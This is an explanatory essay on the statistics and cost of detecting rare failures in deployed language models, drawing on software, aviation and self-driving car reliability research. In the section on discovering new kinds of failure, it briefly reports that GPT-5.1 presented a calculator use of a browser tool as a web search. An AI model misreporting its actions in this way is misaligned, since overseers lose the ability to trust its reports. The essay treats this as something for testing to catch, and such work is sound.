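# The Economics of Finding Rare Failures in Deployed Language Models

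## What is a rare failure, and what does it take to find one?

A language model writes text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice. Before release, developers test the model for outputs they consider unacceptable, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas. A newly trained model often produces bad outputs, so developers train it further to make them uncommon. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how this moves bad outputs into the tails of the model's behaviour, where they may never appear in testing but will appear under heavy use. As this training becomes more effective, testers have to go through more harmless outputs to find each bad one, which raises the cost of each discovery.

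Suppose a model fails once in every 10 million uses. Its developer tests it on 1 million uses before release, and people then use it 10 billion times. If each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n uses is np. The chance that all n uses go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
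|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| Deployment | 10 billion | 1,000 | 100%, to more than 400 decimal places |

The developer will most likely see no failures in testing and then about a thousand in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses almost the same example to describe a limit of the company's own method. A million-sample run is unlikely to turn up a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

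The expected number of failures is np whether or not the uses are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes they are. If failures come in clusters, for instance because one user keeps hitting the same trigger, the deployment still has 1,000 failures on average, but a test of a given size is more likely to miss them all.

Ten billion uses is a modest figure for a popular model. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that rate, ChatGPT receives 10 billion messages in four days, and a one-in-10-million failure happens about 250 times a day. ChatGPT then had just over 700 million weekly users; in September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total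 at 1.2 billion. Test sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), so one day of ChatGPT traffic in 2025 was about 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-query test.

### Failures, judges and rates

A failure here is an output or action that is unacceptable under a stated test. The judge is the classifier, person or other language model that applies the test. Software engineers call the judge an oracle. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judge's verdict, because a judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable answers.

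What a test counts as a failure matters as much as how accurately the judge applies that definition. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, collected 100 answers to each of 90 safety-related prompts from two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed about 5,400 times per 100,000 answers and GPT-OSS about 1,300 times, a ratio of roughly four to one. When Broadwater also counted answers that should have been refusals, the ratio for the same set of answers rose to eleven to one. Counting gibberish as well, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of its answers and Gemma almost never produced, lowered the ratio to two and a half to one.

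The failure rate, p, is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a failure. For a released model, the relevant distribution is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs it receives in real use. The unit also needs stating, because a "use" may be a message, a conversation or a whole task of many steps. If conversations have ten messages each, one failure in 10 million messages is about one in a million conversations. Companies report usage in different units. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), for example, gives Google's API traffic as nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

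A model's failure rate therefore depends on what people use it for, and two groups can face quite different rates from the same model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If each wrong answer counts as a failure, a user with nine tasks of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind would see failures about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41% of the time. The gap can be much wider for rare failures, because one group may routinely type a trigger that another never types.

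The mix of users and tasks also changes over time. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and six months after signing up, people have tried twice as many kinds of task as they had in their first four weeks. A failure rate that a developer measured last year may therefore not apply to this year's users, even if the model has not changed.

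### Rare inputs and unlucky samples

A failure can be rare in two ways. The input that causes it may be rare, such as an odd combination of file format and request that makes the model fail every time. Or the input may be ordinary, and the model may fail on it only rarely because its responses are sampled randomly.

What separates these cases is the elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues define as the probability that one fixed input produces the behaviour in question when the model's answer is sampled afresh. Write D(x) for the share of uses in which input x occurs and e(x) for its elicitation probability. The failure rate is then the sum over all inputs:

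p = Σ D(x) · e(x)

An input that makes up one use in 10 million and always fails contributes as much to p as an input that makes up a tenth of all uses and fails once in a million tries. They are very different problems for a tester. A tester who thinks of the first input will see the failure in a single sample, but repeating other inputs will never reveal it. The second input is surely in the test set already, but the tester would have to run it around a million times to see a failure. Many failures will lie between the two, requiring both a somewhat unusual input and a somewhat unlucky sample.

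In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much unlucky samples matter. They gave five open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no wording designed to get round the models' training. They first took one answer per request with randomness switched off, so that the model always chose its most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request with randomness on and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

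| Model | One answer, no randomness | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column and ten percentage points apart in the second. Some of the size of these jumps may come from errors by the automated judge, because even a very good judge will make mistakes over 10,000 tries per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer. But the Olmo figure implies that, if the judge errs equally often on every request, it wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. That rate could not account for most of the rise in the Llama and Qwen models. These are also small models, and the largest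 commercial ones may behave differently.

An average failure rate over many prompts doesn't show whether failures come from particular prompts or from randomness in sampling; that requires the rate for each prompt. Broadwater found that Gemma failed on about 5.5% of answers with randomness at its lowest setting and 7.6% at a high setting, and takes the 5.5% as a sign that the model's behaviour varies even under cautious settings. But that average could also come from a few prompts that fail every time.

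Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who has precisely measured the failure rate for one phrasing may therefore still know little about the rate across the phrasings people actually use.

### Finding, estimating, bounding, discovering

The phrase "testing for rare failures" covers at least four different activities, and a test that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

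The simplest goal is to find one example. An example proves that the failure is possible and gives engineers something to reproduce and repair, so it helps them decide what to fix. If even one occurrence would be intolerable, an example may also be enough to hold back a release. Testers hunting for examples rightly choose hard and suspicious inputs, so the number they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet the problem. Zhao recalls a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

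Estimating a rate means assigning a value to p. A developer needs that number to choose between two versions of a model, decide which known problem to address first, or predict how many incidents a response team will have to handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate can raise false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. For a grave failure, an underestimate is usually worse because it may lead the developer to release the model.

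Another task is to prove that a rate lies below some limit, which a release decision requires. Zhao gives a hypothetical criterion for a customer-support model, which is accepted only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. A test with no failures can establish such a bound, but the bound is easy to confuse with an estimate. In the opening example, a test of a million uses with no failures gives an estimated rate of zero, but at 95% confidence it excludes only rates above about three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate.

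All of this assumes that somebody knows which failure to look for. Discovering a kind of failure that nobody had listed is a separate task, and it helps determine what to test, monitor and train against next. A judge that checks for weapon instructions will miss an agent that lies about its work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, a failure that no benchmark had a category for. OpenAI reports that an automated audit of simulated conversations for general misbehaviour would have caught it before release.

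One set of tests can sometimes serve several of these purposes. A tester can over-sample risky inputs to find failures, then correct for the over-sampling to estimate the failure rate. To make that correction, the tester must know how much more often each case came up in the test than it would in use.

### What a test costs

Each test case needs an output and a verdict. In Broadwater's experiments, the model read about 600 tokens and wrote about 300 for each answer. The judge, also a language model, then read about 800 and wrote about 100, so judging took half of the 1,800 tokens per case. At that size, the million-use test takes 1.8 billion tokens, and a test long enough to expect a single one-in-10-million failure takes 18 billion. Tasks in which an agent works for hours need far more tokens per case.

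People then have to review what the judge flags, and rarity causes the most trouble at this step. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable output in a thousand, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms over 10 million uses that contain only one real failure. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. A second, stricter automated judge can reduce the number of false alarms, but it uses some extra computing and increases the risk of discarding the real failure.

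The remaining cost is recreating the setting in which the model works. A chat model needs only realistic messages, but an agent works with files, web pages and other programs, and a single task may involve hundreds of such interactions. Running an untested model on live systems is dangerous, and the systems will have changed since the original task anyway. For a trial based on 120,000 of its own employees' agent sessions, OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the tools. To make the replies believable, it gave that model the code repository as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to some outside sources. With this help, the simulated sessions passed for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% without it; at 50%, the checker could only guess. Most of this effort comes before the first test case runs, so its cost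 per case falls as the test grows, whereas the total cost of generating, judging and reviewing rises with every case.

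## How much does random testing cost as failures get rarer?

Plain sampling means drawing test cases at random from a chosen distribution, usually that of deployment, and counting failures. The tester needs no theory about where the failures are and can work out in advance how many cases to draw. The formulas below assume that the failure rate p stays fixed, that the tests are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes.

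Reaching the first failure takes 1/p tests on average. Luck matters a good deal, since a tester who stops after exactly 1/p tests still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, set 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

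The same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test passes. If the true rate were above 3/n, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. After n passing tests, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 1,000 passing tests rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

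Measuring the rate takes far more tests. The number of failures varies by about √(np) around its average of np, so the relative error r (the standard error divided by the rate) is about 1/√(np). Rearranging gives:

n ≈ 1/(p r²)

To measure a failure rate with a relative error of r, the tester has to collect 1/r² failures, however rare they are. A 10% error therefore takes 100 failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of one in 100,000, which takes 10 million runs to measure with a standard error of one in a million, or 10% of the rate.

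| Failure rate (p) | One failure on average (1/p) | 95% chance of a failure, or clean tests to show the rate is below p (3/p) | Rate measured with 10% error (100/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion |
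| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Most benchmarks are too small to test for failures rarer than those in the table's first row. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of a school maths problem and took the majority vote of 16 answers to each. GPT-OSS-20B got 0.0254% of the variants wrong and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 0.0614%. Both models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often. On a random test of 1,000 variants, GPT-OSS would get a perfect score 78% of the time and Qwen 54% of the time.

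### Repeating the same prompts

One response to this problem is to run a fixed set of prompts many times. Broadwater calls this accelerated prompt stress testing, after a practice in electronics where engineers heat or shake components so that weak ones fail sooner. The tester may also raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. But in the main experiment, raising it from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three of the four models, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%.

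On a conventional version of the benchmark, with three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt and the broadest definition of failure, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that repeated sampling reveals differences that don't show up in benchmark scores.

Part of this contrast probably arose because the two stages judged or scored answers differently. Extra answers to the same prompts make an average more precise but don't push it up or down. The benchmark gives half marks to an answer that avoids direct harm without clearly refusing, and on that scale Gemma's 9,000 answers would score about 0.88. Chance is unlikely to have lifted the smaller sample of 270 answers to 0.978. The repetition did reveal prompts that fail only some of the time, since for every model, fewer prompts had a perfect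 record after the longer test.

Broadwater also reports that the estimates settle after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is true for failure rates of several percent, but it would not hold for rare failures. Even 9,000 answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 3,000.

The calculation treats each answer as an independent trial. Broadwater describes this as an approximation, since answers may be linked through shared servers or other hidden state, which would make the uncertainty larger than the formulas give. Reusing prompts causes a bigger problem when generalising to other prompts. If m answers share each prompt and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then n answers provide about as much information about the wider population as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 9,000 answers would be equivalent to about 178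 independent ones. Zhao gives a similar warning about responses that share a user, a conversation or a retrieved document. For estimating a deployment rate, testing new prompts is usually a better use of the budget than repeating old ones.

### The price of a failure

To convert these numbers into dollars, suppose that a chat response costs $0.01 to generate and $0.002 to judge, that the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000, and that a person charges $5 to review each flag. False alarms then add $0.0005 per test, for a total of $0.0125. Reviewing each real failure costs another $5, which matters only in the top rows of the next table. The table's last column is for an agent task, assumed to cost $5 per run.

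| Failure rate (p) | Chat: one failure on average | Chat: 95% chance of a failure | Chat: rate with 10% error | Agent: one failure on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | $12.50 | $37.50 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | $125 | $375 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | $1,250 | $3,750 | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | $12,500 | $37,500 | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | $125,000 | $375,000 | $12.5 million | $50 million |
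| 10⁻⁸ | $1.25 million | $3.75 million | $125 million | $500 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | $1.25 billion | $5 billion |

The price of a response varies widely. In a typical Broadwater test, the model reads 600 tokens and writes 300. At that size, a cent per response corresponds to about $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Broadwater paid much less by using small models and a cheap judge. At those prices, 11,250 tests cost $0.95, less than a hundredth of a cent each. If the judge's error rate and the reviewer's fee stayed the same, finding a one-in-a-million failure would then cost about $580, including $500 for people to review false alarms. By contrast, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would cost $0.25 per response at $25 per million tokens, and finding the same failure would cost about $250,000.

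A tenfold fall in the price of a test moves a developer down just one row of the table, so cheaper inference, which a later section covers, helps steadily but slowly. For chat, a budget of $1 million buys 80 million tests. If none fails, the developer can exclude failure rates above about four in 100 million. The same budget buys 200,000 agent runs, which, if none fails, would let the developer exclude only rates above 1.5 in 100,000.

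### When the judge errs more often than the model

At p = 10⁻⁶, a million tests contain one real failure on average, along with about 100 false alarms from the assumed judge, so only about 1% of the flags are real. A tester who counted flags without reviewing them would report a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. That figure would hardly change if the next version were ten times safer, because nearly all of it comes from the judge's errors. At p = 10⁻⁹, only one flag in 100,000 is real, and the reviews alone cost $500,000 per failure found.

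A tester can skip the reviews by measuring the judge's false-alarm rate, f, and subtracting it from the rate of flags, but this takes more tests because the number of false alarms varies randomly. The required number becomes (f + p)/(p² r²). With f = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻⁶, estimating p with a 10% error takes about 10 billion tests, compared with 100 million if people review the flags. The tester would also have to know f to within a tenth of a percent of its value.

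Reviewing flagged outputs doesn't find the failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of failures, n clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 3.75/n. Measuring how many failures the judge misses is also expensive. At p = 10⁻⁶, a person reading unflagged outputs at random would find about one missed failure in every five million, at a cost of $25 million. Testers therefore have to check the judge on failures they already have, which may not resemble the ones they are looking for.

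Broadwater checked the judge by reading 100 of its verdicts. Even if all 100 were right, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, more than twice the rate at which GPT-OSS gave harmful answers.

Adding a second judge reduces false alarms less than multiplying the two judges' error rates would suggest. If two judges each wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable responses, and their errors were independent, both would flag only one in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this calculation is too optimistic for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to two judges reading an ambiguous response.

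### Clearing a whole deployment

Suppose a developer wants to show that a deployment of N uses will probably have no failures, and will accept 0.05 expected failures, or roughly a 5% chance of at least one. The failure rate must then be below 0.05/N. By the rule of three, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, so the developer needs n = 60N clean tests. For a deployment of 10 billion uses, that is 600 billion tests, or $7.5 billion at the assumed chat price. Accepting one expected failure would still require three clean tests for every deployed use.

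A model also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through without a failure. For a 95% chance, its rate has to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and has watched it run for t hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it will last another s hours is t/(t + s), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Applied to a language model, the chance of N clean uses after n clean tests is n/(n + N), which reaches 95% when the test is 19 times as large as the deployment (n = 19N). The rule of three gives a larger figure, 60N, because it requires 95% confidence that the chance of a clean deployment is at least 95%. The 19N figure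 requires only that this chance be 95% when averaged over the possible failure rates.

### What aircraft and cars have already shown

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this target still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so it isn't extravagant. But an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours without a failure to conclude that the system had an even chance of running another billion without one.

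*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, reached the same conclusion. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, seeing a single failure takes 10 billion hours of testing on average. That is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and test budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

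Fixing bugs during testing did not make the approach practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed the first bugs. They fitted a curve to this improvement and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

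Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that handles few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3. They set this case aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second. Chat models fit it better, because a developer can run millions of unrelated conversations in parallel without waiting for users to type. The main limits are then money and the judge. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They say that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle (the judge) had become more important. They also deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing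 can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

Cars have a less demanding target but are slower to test. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If 100 cars drove day and night at 25 miles an hour, the first task would take 12.5 years and the second would take 400 years.

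Showing that one system is better than another takes even more testing. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. The same formula gives about 124/p tests for a language model that fails 20% less often than a predecessor whose failure rate, p, is already known. At p = 10⁻⁶, that is 124 million tests, or about $1.5 million at the chat price. A developer that improves its model in small steps may therefore be unable to afford the tests to confirm that any one step helped.

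### Can other evidence replace the tests?

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) quotes another member, Derek Jones, who objected to RAND's figure of 400 years. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the same miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND was asking what a developer could show before mass use, when no such fleet exists. Jones's point is stronger for language models, because a developer can run a very large test in private. But running the test faster doesn't reduce the number of tests to pay for. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use would bring more miles and quicker safety gains. A later section discusses this trade-off.

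Developers usually have some evidence of safety before they test a whole system, because they design safeguards and check individual parts first. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much such evidence could reduce the road testing a self-driving car needs. It assumes only that an assessor has some level of confidence, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. One with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million.

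Prior evidence changes the 3 in the rule of three's 3/p to about 0.75 or 5.2. A fourfold reduction is useful, but it is smaller than the difference between adjacent rows of the cost table. At 95% prior confidence, the method requires no testing because the assessor already believes the conclusion, so the argument depends entirely on where that confidence came from.

A developer's track record can supply only some of the confidence needed. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But to use that figure in the calculation above, the developer would have to know that all eight earlier models were 100 times safer than required, and showing this by random sampling would take 300/p clean tests per model. Mathematical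 proofs avoid the sampling problem, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected a combination of good design, a good record and clean tests to justify more confidence than any of these alone, but not dramatically more.

Evidence from past use also counts for less when the system changes. Chambers argues that changing a single parameter in a neural network invalidates any safety claim based on past operating hours. Zhao and colleagues let some of the old evidence carry over. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs 170 million, more than the original did,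 because the strong prior belief applied to the old version and carries over only in part. For a language model with a limit of one failure in a million, the equivalent figures are about 200,000 and 1.9 million new tests, which would cost about $2,600 and $23,000 at the chat price. For an agent at $5 a run, the new tests would cost about $1 million or $9 million after each update.

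## What if there are many kinds of failure, each rarer than the last?

The costs so far assume a single failure rate. But a model can fail in many unrelated ways, and a developer who has fixed the common ones still has the rarer ones left. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where the errors that survive testing are each unlikely to occur but together often cause failures at a significant rate.

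Suppose a model has K kinds of failure, and kind i occurs in a share pᵢ of uses. The chance that n random tests all miss kind i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds found after n tests is therefore:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The unseen failure mass is the combined rate of all the kinds that testing has not yet found. Its expected value is:

M(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If the developer fixes every kind it finds, and every fix works perfectly, M(n) is the failure rate that remains at release.

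Testing can help one model much more than another with the same overall failure rate. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, always in the same way, a million tests will show the failure about 100 times, and fixing it eliminates the failures entirely. If the same overall rate comes from 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10 million uses, a million tests will still show about 100 failures, but they will be of about 95 different kinds. Fixing all of those leaves about 90% of the failure rate in place.

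### A limit on what remains

Common kinds of failure add little to the unseen mass because testing almost certainly finds them. Extremely rare kinds also add little, because they hardly ever happen. The worst ones lie in between. Setting the derivative of p(1 − p)ⁿ to zero shows that a kind contributes most when p = 1/(n + 1), which is practically 1/n. Its contribution is then just under 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up K kinds gives:

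M(n) < K/(en)

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, derived this bound for a program that has run for a given time. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed that it also holds for separate tests. The bound applies whatever the individual failure rates are.

With 1,000 kinds of failure and a million tests, the bound is 0.00037, or one use in 2,700. The worst case is when every kind occurs at a rate of one in a million uses. Testing would then find about 632 kinds, and the 368 it missed would cause 3.7 million failures over 10 billion uses.

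Halving the bound takes twice as many tests. After 2 million tests, the most damaging kinds of failure are those that occur once in 2 million uses, and each adds half as much to the bound as before. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 368 million tests, which would cost $4.6 million at the previous section's chat price of $0.0125 per test. Lowering it to one in 10 million would cost $46 million.

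The rule of three can give a much tighter bound than K/(en), and it doesn't require knowing K. A million tests without a failure rule out rates above three in a million with 95% confidence. But a model with many kinds of failure is unlikely to pass a million tests in a row. The K/(en) bound allows for failures during testing, provided that the developer fixes each one, but it limits only the average remaining rate and doesn't come with 95% confidence.

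The bound also depends on a guess at K, the number of faults, and a guess that is ten times too low makes the bound ten times too low. Bishop applied the bound to field data from a commercial switching product, assuming 50% more faults than users had found. Bishop's derivation assumes that someone notices and fixes every failure immediately, that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that the mix of uses stays the same.

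Bishop uses a small program with two branches of equal length to show how much a change in that mix can matter. If 99% of the tests go down one branch and users then divide evenly between the two, the bound rises 17-fold. If the tests divide evenly, the bound stays the same whichever branch users prefer. Similar arithmetic applies to a chatbot with half its kinds of failure in English and half in other languages. If 99% of the tests are in English but only half the use is, the bound rises about 25-fold. Dividing the tests equally between English and other languages would give the same bound for any mix of users.

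### Estimating what testing missed

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, developed an estimate of the unseen mass that doesn't require K. The tester counts the kinds of failure that appeared exactly once, f₁, and divides by the number of tests:

M ≈ f₁/n

This works because the chance of seeing kind i exactly once in n tests is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all the kinds and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 tests. For large n, this is almost the same as the expected unseen mass after n tests.

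If a million tests turn up 20 kinds of failure exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 2 in 100,000. Over 10 billion uses, that would mean 200,000 failures of kinds not seen in testing. The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where n is the number of tests and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If f₂ is 10, the standard error is about 0.6 in 100,000, or a third of the estimate.

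The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. An unseen mass of 2 in 100,000 could consist of 20 kinds that each occur once in a million uses, or of 20,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion. Another million tests would find about 13 of the 20 kinds and reduce the unseen mass by 63%. With 20,000 kinds, the same tests would find about 20 of them and reduce the unseen mass by only 0.1%.

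The estimate also doesn't show how bad the missing failures are, since a garbled table and usable instructions for a nerve agent each count as one kind. A tester can make a separate estimate for severe failures, but if testing has found none, that estimate is zero. The only upper limit then comes from the rule of three, and after a million tests that limit is still 30,000 severe failures in 10 billion uses.

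### Why new kinds get more expensive

A discovery curve shows how many kinds of failure a tester has found as the number of tests grows. Its shape depends on how the failure rates are distributed. Suppose the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with ten kinds between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, ten more between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and so on.

After n tests, the tester will have found nearly all the kinds that are much more common than 1/n and almost none that are much rarer. Running ten times as many tests in total moves this boundary down by a factor of ten and reveals about ten more kinds. Each batch of ten therefore costs nine times as much as all the testing before it. If there are c kinds for every factor of ten, then:

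S(10n) − S(n) ≈ c and M(n) ≈ 0.43c/n

The next table uses c = 10 and the same chat price. Its last two columns describe a deployment of 10 billion uses, assuming the developer fixes everything found in testing and nothing afterwards.

| Total tests | Total cost | New kinds found since previous row | Failures of unseen kinds in use | Unseen kinds that appear in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $12,500 | – | 43,000 | 40 |
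| 10 million | $125,000 | 10 | 4,300 | 30 |
| 100 million | $1.25 million | 10 | 430 | 20 |
| 1 billion | $12.5 million | 10 | 43 | 10 |
| 10 billion | $125 million | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The cost of finding one more kind rises from about $11,000 in the second row to more than $11 million in the last. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the developer is more concerned with total harm or with new kinds of failure. The number of failures falls tenfold with each row until only a handful are left, so extra spending keeps reducing total harm substantially until then. The number of surprises falls much more slowly. If any new kind could be catastrophic on its first appearance, spending $1.25 million instead of $12,500 only halves the number of chances for a catastrophe.

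### What software testers found

Some of the best data on how failure rates vary come from the study of nine IBM products mentioned earlier, which Ed Adams of IBM published in 1984. Many customers ran the same code, so even faults that caused a failure only once in thousands of years of running were found. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) gives the full distribution, averaged here over the nine products.

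| Average time between failures caused by one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Fixing the faults in the top two rows would remove more than 60% of the known faults but prevent less than 3% of failures. The rarest group made up 31% to 34% of the faults in every product. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) argue from the same data that errors per thousand lines of code are a misleading measure of reliability.

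Each row's faults are about three times as rare as those in the row below, so an even spread on a logarithmic scale would put 12.5% of the faults in each row. IBM's faults were concentrated at the rare end. Within this range, each threefold increase in testing would find more new faults than the previous one, but never three times as many, so the cost per new fault would still rise, but more slowly than in the even-spread example.

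Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their tests from expected use. They calculate that such tests increase the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program. But their calculation gives every failure equal weight. If a fault in the top row could cause a disaster, a tester might have good reason to look for it even though it accounts for almost none of the failures.

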